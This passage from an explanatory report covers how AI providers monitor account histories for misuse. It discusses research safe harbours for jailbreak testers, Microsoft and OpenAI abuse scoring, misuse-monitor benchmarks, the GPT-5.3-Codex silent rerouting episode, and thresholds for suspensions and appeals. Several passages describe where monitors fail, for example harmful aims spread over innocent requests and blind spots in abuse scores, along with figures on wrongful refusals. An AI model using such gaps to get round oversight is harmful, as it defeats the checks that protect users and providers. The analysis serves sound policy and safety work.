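Longpre and colleagues argue that many honest researchers were in this last position. In 2024, the terms of several major AI companies prohibited jailbreaks and other attempts to get round safeguards, even for research. According to the paper, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper omits most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check whether every suspension was a mistake.

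Longpre and colleagues argue for protecting researchers because uncertainty can affect what they test and report. A researcher who loses an account may also lose access needed for other work. People may avoid testing a dangerous weakness and choose a safer topic, or find a weakness and tell only a few friends. Criminals have less reason to worry about a company's terms, so the rules could discourage people who would report a weakness more than those who would exploit it. The evidence comes largely from informal discussions among researchers, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out people the rules had already deterred.

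They propose two safe harbours, or promises of protection for people who follow agreed rules:

- In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research.
- In a technical safe harbour, it makes reasonable efforts not to penalise the researcher's account, and restores the account if it does so by mistake.

In return, researchers would report weaknesses promptly, stay within the systems covered by the policy and avoid harming users or accessing their data. The company wouldn't have sole power to decide who had acted in good faith, which Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves at the time.

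The man in account B could also call himself a researcher. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from malicious users is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbour. But they argue that protection would depend on how people behaved, so a company could withdraw it from anyone who broke the rules.

This answer is more convincing for lawsuits than for access to a model. A company can investigate before deciding whether to sue, and it loses little by waiting. But if it leaves the man's account open while it investigates, he can keep trying new excuses, and if the company later finds bad faith, it can't take back an answer he has already used. Keeping the content filter on in the meantime would reduce the risk, but some prompts could still get past it.

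Checking researchers in advance avoids some of this delay. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and other trusted organisations could approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse of that access. The provider would then have a record to check, and the approving organisation would have a reason to be careful. This would suit a doctoral student better than the hobbyist at the cannabis farm. It could also favour well-connected people, as Longpre and colleagues say many already believed the companies' own access programmes did.

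Some companies have moved in this direction. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI added academic research on model safety to its existing safe harbour, although the exact scope of the protection remained unclear. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched its model policy as a shared standard that companies could adopt. CyberScoop reports that the policy builds partly on a US Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research. The HackerOne policy's protection may not cover conduct such as withholding findings until somebody pays or copying a system to build a competitor.

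*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends protection from lawsuits and account suspensions, but not blanket immunity. It notes that developers can publish explicit permission to test, and promise not to retaliate against people who report weaknesses, without waiting for legislation.

Such rules would also give reviewers something to check besides a person's stated motive. If an unregistered researcher reported a weakness before the company contacted her, and her prompts match the report, her explanation is much more credible than one she offers only after a suspension. A dishonest user could report a minor finding as cover, so reviewers would still need to compare the report with all of the account's other requests.

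## How whole histories are scored, reviewed and acted on

A provider with millions of users doesn't have time to compare each person's explanation by hand with all the other requests from their account. Providers therefore use software to score the histories first and have people review only the difficult cases.

### Microsoft's route from a flag to a decision

Microsoft monitors Azure OpenAI for repeated content or behaviour that may break its code of conduct. Microsoft describes the process in four stages:

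1. Classifiers look for harmful content in prompts and responses and rate its severity.
2. Algorithms score the pattern of use. They consider how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems intentional.
3. A language model or an employee reviews flagged material to check the result.
4. If the review confirms abuse above a certain threshold, Microsoft emails the customer.

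The second stage uses ratings of severity and intent as well as the number of blocks. Six mild insults and six requests for help with violence would give the same count, but their severity ratings should differ. Microsoft gives repeated jailbreak attempts as an example of conduct that suggests intent. Authorised testers also make such attempts, so a high intent score doesn't establish a harmful purpose.

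The customer here is the company that pays for Azure, and it may have thousands of users. A single persistent visitor to a shop's chatbot could therefore raise the shop's score.

In the third stage, a language model reviews prompts by default, and Microsoft doesn't store the prompts reviewed this way. An employee may step in when the automated review produces a low-confidence result in a complex case, or when no automated review is available. Only authorised employees can do this, and they must use secured computers and have a manager approve their access. If a customer's resources are in the European Economic Area, the reviewers work there too.

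A second automated review is useful only if its result can differ from the first. If the reviewing model reacts to the same alarming words as the classifier, it will repeat the classifier's mistakes. Microsoft does not report how often a review overturns a flag.

### A score for each user

A shop that receives Microsoft's email has to find out which of its visitors caused the trouble. Microsoft offers a report on "potentially abusive" users for this purpose. To get the report, the shop must have a content filter, send an identifier for each user with every request, and provide its own database for the results. The identifier should be a random string, so it doesn't reveal the user's name.

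For each user on the list, the report gives an abuse score from 0 to 1, the recent trend in that score, and the number and share of abusive requests, both overall and by category. A model produces the score by analysing the user's requests and behaviour, and a higher score means a higher risk. Microsoft's description leaves out several things that a customer would need in order to interpret a score of, say, 0.8:

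- which signals the model uses and how much weight each one has
- how far back it looks
- what score puts a user on the list
- how often users with that score turn out to be abusive

Suppose one user has sent 6 abusive requests out of 12, and another has sent 40 out of 4,000. The report shows both the share and the count, but the customer can't tell from the description which user would get the higher score. A score of 0.8 may only mean that the user ranks above most others, and it doesn't mean there is an 80% chance of abuse.

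The score may also miss some kinds of misconduct entirely. The same dashboard's charts of blocked requests cover four categories: hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. If the abuse score relies on the same categories, the man in account B could spend weeks trying to take his aunt's savings and keep a score near zero.

Microsoft advises customers to combine the report with other signals before they slow down or suspend a user. Customers can also estimate how likely abuse is at different scores among their own users. For example, a customer could investigate 50 users who score above 0.8 and 50 who score between 0.4 and 0.6. If 20 of the first group and 5 of the second turn out to be abusive, the chance of abuse in that application is 40% for a high score and 10% for a middling one.

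### How much a user's history adds

Since Microsoft publishes no error rates, the best evidence on such systems comes from experiments. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests. The harmful users had spread a dangerous task in biology or cybersecurity over requests that looked innocent one by one. The harmless users asked questions about related subjects that leading models almost never refuse to answer. Because the subjects are related, the test is harder than one in which harmless users ask about recipes and holiday plans, and closer to telling a fraud analyst from a fraudster.

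The monitor first scored every request separately. It then gave up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests to a language model, which decided whether the user was harmful. The results are AUROC scores, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Judging single requests | Judging the user's most suspicious requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, with extra training for this task | 0.76 | 0.79 |
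| Llama-3-70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

History helped the larger model much more, presumably because it was better at identifying how separate requests were related. But false positives rose considerably for every classifier when harmful requests made up only a small part of a user's history.

Selecting the most suspicious requests also creates a problem for busy users. If 1% of a harmless person's requests look bad out of context, she will have 30 of them after 3,000 requests, enough to fill the monitor's whole list. The model would then receive none of her 2,970 ordinary requests. The experiment stopped at 400 requests, so it doesn't show how serious this problem would become.

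Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, asked when a monitor raises the alarm, as well as whether it does. They built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In one part of the test, a user leads the agent to a harmful goal through a series of smaller requests. The researchers counted a flag as well timed if it came after the agent's first harmful step but no later than the completion of the goal. They allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts:

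| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful transcripts flagged | Flagged at the right time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The latest message only | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole history, for the combined purpose of the tasks | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole history, for what the agent is doing now | 94.3% | 43.3% |

These results are for one model, Gemma 4, and the two columns may use different thresholds. Reading the whole history clearly helped the monitor find harmful transcripts, but it didn't always improve the timing of its flags. Almost all the badly timed flags came too early. The researchers examined 21 early flags and found that many concerned preparatory steps, and in one case nothing harmful had happened yet. A company that suspends people at the first flag would therefore often act before it had much evidence to show them.

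The 10% limit is also generous, since it would allow 1,000 false alerts for every 10,000 harmless conversations.

Pramod and colleagues also tested monitors on refusals, by changing copies of the harmful transcripts so that the agent refuses at the point where the harm would have begun. With most of the models they tried, monitors meant to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The researchers count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. A company looking for deliberate probing might count many of them as correct, because the user still asked for something harmful.

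All of this is synthetic. Gemma 4 wrote every agent's messages and simulated its tools, and language models marked where the harm began. When a second model marked 40 transcripts, it chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them, so the boundary between "early" and "on time" is uncertain.

### Comparing several accounts

A user's history is incomplete if the user has several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for related activity across accounts. It works in four steps:

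1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system computes an embedding of the request and its context.
3. It places the request in a cluster with similar ones from other accounts.
4. If the request is suspicious enough, or the cluster has collected enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together.

The fourth step is slow, but few requests reach it, so about 99% of the traffic suffered almost no extra delay. The researchers hid simulated attacks in harmless traffic and compared their monitor with one that reads each conversation separately:

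| Harmless traffic for each unit of harmful traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Separate conversations | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Separate conversations | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The monitor helped in both settings, though it caught fewer attacks when they were rarer. In a stream with 27,200 harmless conversations, a refusal rate of 1.47% means about 400 wrongful refusals.

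Security workers would probably fare worse than this, since the harmless traffic consisted of programming tasks and web chats. The researchers also classed hacking competition exercises as forbidden, only for the test. Their figures measure how well the monitor recognises a kind of activity, not whether it can recognise a harmful purpose.

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor. One problem they found was that ambiguous requests stayed in its memory too long and caused many false positives. The researchers responded by removing duplicates and showing the language model only the most suspicious requests. An operator who keeps strikes against accounts may face a similar problem if old, doubtful strikes never expire.

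To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variants of them in new sessions and under new user names. It was more likely to flag a request when related activity had built up in other sessions, but a longer conversation made little difference after the first few thousand words. But strangers often paste in the same jailbreak, so a cluster of similar requests is better evidence that people copied from the same source than that they shared a plan.

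### Misuse that triggers few blocks

A person can pursue a harmful aim through requests that no filter would block. For example, Brown and colleagues describe people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. The applicants asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, both very common requests. Only the false identities made these requests harmful, and no single request mentioned them.

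A clean log is therefore weak evidence that an account is harmless, and how weak depends on the kind of misuse. In the earlier worked example, 60% of probing accounts and 1% of the others triggered an alert, so a clean log multiplies the odds of probing by 0.40 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.4, which is mildly reassuring. But if only 5% of people who spread a harmful aim over innocent requests ever triggered an alert, a clean log would hardly change the odds of this kind of misuse, multiplying them by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96.

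OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a programming model, lists an "under-studied" risk that attackers might get useful help entirely through requests the company classes as low-risk.

### OpenAI's graded responses

When the evidence does point to misuse, a provider has several choices short of closing an account. OpenAI describes the following ones for GPT-5, where its main concern is dangerous information about biology and chemistry:

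| Response | When OpenAI uses it | Who is affected | Way back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delayed output | A user may be breaking the rules | One user | The answer appears if an extra check finds no problem |
| Errors and a warning email | High-risk requests keep coming | The organisation | The organisation stops the requests |
| Block on an identifier | OpenAI is highly confident of a violation | One user | None at present |
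| Loss of access to the model | High-risk requests continue after the warning, usually for seven days | The organisation | Not stated |

The identifier in the third row is the `safety_identifier`, a string that a developer sends with each request to show which user it came from. OpenAI recommends it but doesn't require it. It lets OpenAI block a single visitor who asks about nerve agents, when otherwise the whole shop could lose access. OpenAI's warnings about an identifier can also be sent to the developer's support team if the developer chooses.

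OpenAI asks developers to convert each user's email address or user name into a code with a hash function, which always gives the same code for the same input but is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then recognize a returning user without knowing who they are. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* suggests a session ID. This identifies people much less reliably, since a blocked visitor who starts a new session would presumably look like a new person. OpenAI also asks developers to stop blocked users from opening another account.

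Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how applications that use its service can pass a similar identifier to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, so that the provider can act against a single user. We found no comparable public account of the steps Anthropic then takes.

For suspected cyber misuse, OpenAI says it may temporarily withdraw access to its most capable cyber models once suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the developer sends user identifiers, OpenAI can limit this to the affected user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access.

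### The Codex case

Such a system affected some developers in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, a precaution the company took because it couldn't rule that capability out. Fortune (2026) reported that paying users could use the model for everyday programming, but that OpenAI was holding back full automated access and restricting high-risk security work.

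OpenAI checked conversations in two stages. A fast classifier picked out anything related to cybersecurity, and a second model then classified it as high-risk or not. The company also recorded strikes against each account, and experts reviewed the accounts that caused more concern.

In the system card, OpenAI reports how the second model performed on difficult examples that security experts had labelled:

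| Text | High-risk examples caught | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

On these examples, nearly two thirds of the flagged prompts and three quarters of the flagged responses were not high-risk. OpenAI had chosen to accept more mistaken flags in order to catch more dangerous material. The examples were borderline cases and jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version, so the figures don't describe ordinary traffic. Ordinary requests are easier to judge, which would raise precision, but far fewer of them are dangerous, which would lower it.

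OpenAI could respond to a flag by sending the request to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cyber skills, instead of refusing it. OpenAI's help page on these checks, *Cyber Safety*, explains that affected users could regain the newer model by verifying their identity through Trusted Access. According to Daniel Vaughan's April 2026 blog post, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, repeated flags could lead OpenAI to redirect all of an account's requests, including those unrelated to security.

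Users can easily miss this kind of restriction because they still get an answer. At first, only a test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed a notice. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a paying user says the model became slower and began to feel different one afternoon. The user turned on detailed logs and found the older model's name in an entry from 12 February. A follow-up comment reports that the same thing happened again even after identity verification.

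Other developers were angrier. One accused OpenAI, in the company's forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, of using false alarms about cybersecurity to lock people out. Vaughan counts dozens of reports of false positives on the project's GitHub page, though these can't show what share of developers OpenAI wrongly flagged.

A software bug seems to have caused at least some of the trouble, according to one commenter in a Hacker News discussion started by usefulposter. The commenter wrote that the bug had led OpenAI to flag some users for cyber abuse by mistake, and that the company appeared to have fixed it. OpenAI expected its checks to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but no company statement on the size of the error has turned up.

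On the same help page, OpenAI said it planned to replace account-level checks with request-level checks in most cases. Suppose a developer sends 200 requests a day and the monitor wrongly flags three. With request-level checks, she gets three weaker answers, but with account-level checks, she could get 200 a day until she verifies her identity or the restriction ends.

Request-level checks also have a drawback, because they ignore the account's history. OpenAI's system card describes enforcement against accounts as "relatively coarse-grained", but also argues that serious cyber risk is best assessed by looking at whole campaigns. A company could address both concerns by using the history to decide which accounts to investigate, while redirecting only the requests that seem dangerous.

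It isn't clear how far OpenAI has carried out its plan. Vaughan was still describing account-wide redirection at the end of April. For developers who use its API, OpenAI may still temporarily suspend access for a user or an entire organisation. It notes that the safeguards in Codex are different.

### How much evidence each response needs

The Codex developers lost some quality and some time. A suspended customer may lose a business, so a company should want much stronger evidence before it suspends anyone. We can make this more precise by comparing each response with the next milder one:

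probability needed = extra cost ÷ (extra cost + extra harm prevented)

The extra cost is what the harsher response adds if the account is harmless, and the extra harm prevented is what it adds if the account is malicious. Here is an example with invented costs, all in the same units:

| Response | Cost if the account is harmless | Harm prevented if it is malicious | Probability of malice needed |
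| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for context | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Slow down answers for extra checks | 4 | 36 | 15% |
| Restrict to a weaker model | 24 | 66 | 40% |
| Suspend | 204 | 86 | 90% |

For example, suspension does 180 more units of harm to a harmless user than restriction does, but prevents only 20 more units of harm by a malicious one. It is better only if the probability of malice is above 180 ÷ (180 + 20), or 90%. If suspension were the only option, 70% would be enough. Having milder responses available is therefore a good reason to suspend fewer people.

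The last column concerns malice, so we can't use the probability of probing directly. In the earlier example, an alert alone raised that probability to about 6%. If half of all probers were malicious, the probability of malice would be 3%. That is too low to justify even a question to the user, but it may well justify reading the prompts. On the same assumption, the man in account B, who has a 78% probability of probing, would have a 39% probability of malice, just below the threshold for a restriction. The content of his requests, including one about coaching his aunt on what to tell the bank, should raise the probability above that threshold.

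The thresholds fall when the possible harm is greater. If every figure for harm prevented were ten times as large, a restriction would need a probability of only about 6%, and a suspension about 47%. A company worried about biological weapons can reasonably act on evidence that would be far too weak for cheque fraud. It should also expect to punish more innocent people, which makes having no way to unblock an identifier harder to defend.

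Each response has drawbacks that the numbers don't capture. Asking users for context lets honest people explain themselves, but a liar can answer too. Delays annoy everyone equally. When a restriction is unannounced, as the early ones in Codex were, users don't know to object, so the company may never learn that it restricted someone by mistake.

### Appeals

A good appeals process reduces the harm done by a wrongful suspension. If it cut the table's figure for this harm from 204 to 64, the probability needed for a suspension would fall from 90% to 67%. The process has to be fast to achieve this, because much of the damage to a business may occur in the first few days.

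Microsoft normally gives customers a chance to explain or correct the behaviour, but may not do so when abuse is severe or keeps recurring. A customer whose behaviour is wrongly rated severe could therefore lose that initial chance to contest the rating. For cyber restrictions, OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access back before a seven-day period ends. Its GPT-5 rules have a separate period of roughly seven days, in which an organisation must stop high-risk requests or lose access. Codex users could report wrongly redirected requests with a feedback command.

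Most of these routes are for the customer that holds the account with the provider. A visitor to the shop's chatbot has no contract with OpenAI and may not know that OpenAI supplies the model. If OpenAI blocks the visitor's identifier, the shop has to investigate and explain what happened. Even if the shop concludes that the visitor was innocent, OpenAI can't currently lift the block.

An appeal can also supply new evidence, provided that it gives the reviewer something to check, such as a registered test.

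### Privacy and missing records

Reviewers can judge an appeal properly only if they can see what happened, and privacy rules may prevent this. Some Azure customers handle confidential material and don't want Microsoft to store their prompts or let employees read them. They can apply for modified abuse monitoring, which removes human review. Microsoft warns that its detection may then be less accurate, and that customers should be ready to respond to a notice to avoid an interruption.

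The people who most need confidentiality may also most need a human reviewer. For example, a criminal defence firm has good reasons to keep its prompts private, but its questions about stolen goods and forged signatures look suspicious to software. A person would probably understand them within a minute.

OpenAI offers some organisations zero data retention, under which it doesn't keep their prompts and responses. For its most capable cyber models, it adds checks on individual requests from these organisations, so a suspicious request may produce an error immediately, even in the middle of an answer. OpenAI doesn't explain why it adds these checks, but it's probably because it can't read the history later. It may still restrict a user or the whole organisation if suspicious activity passes a threshold. OpenAI would then have a record that something triggered its monitor, but not the text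 needed to check whether the monitor was right.

The customer may still have that text in its own logs, in which case it can read the disputed requests and decide how much to show the provider. Otherwise, neither side can check whether six flags came from six attempts at fraud or from one message that a program sent six times.
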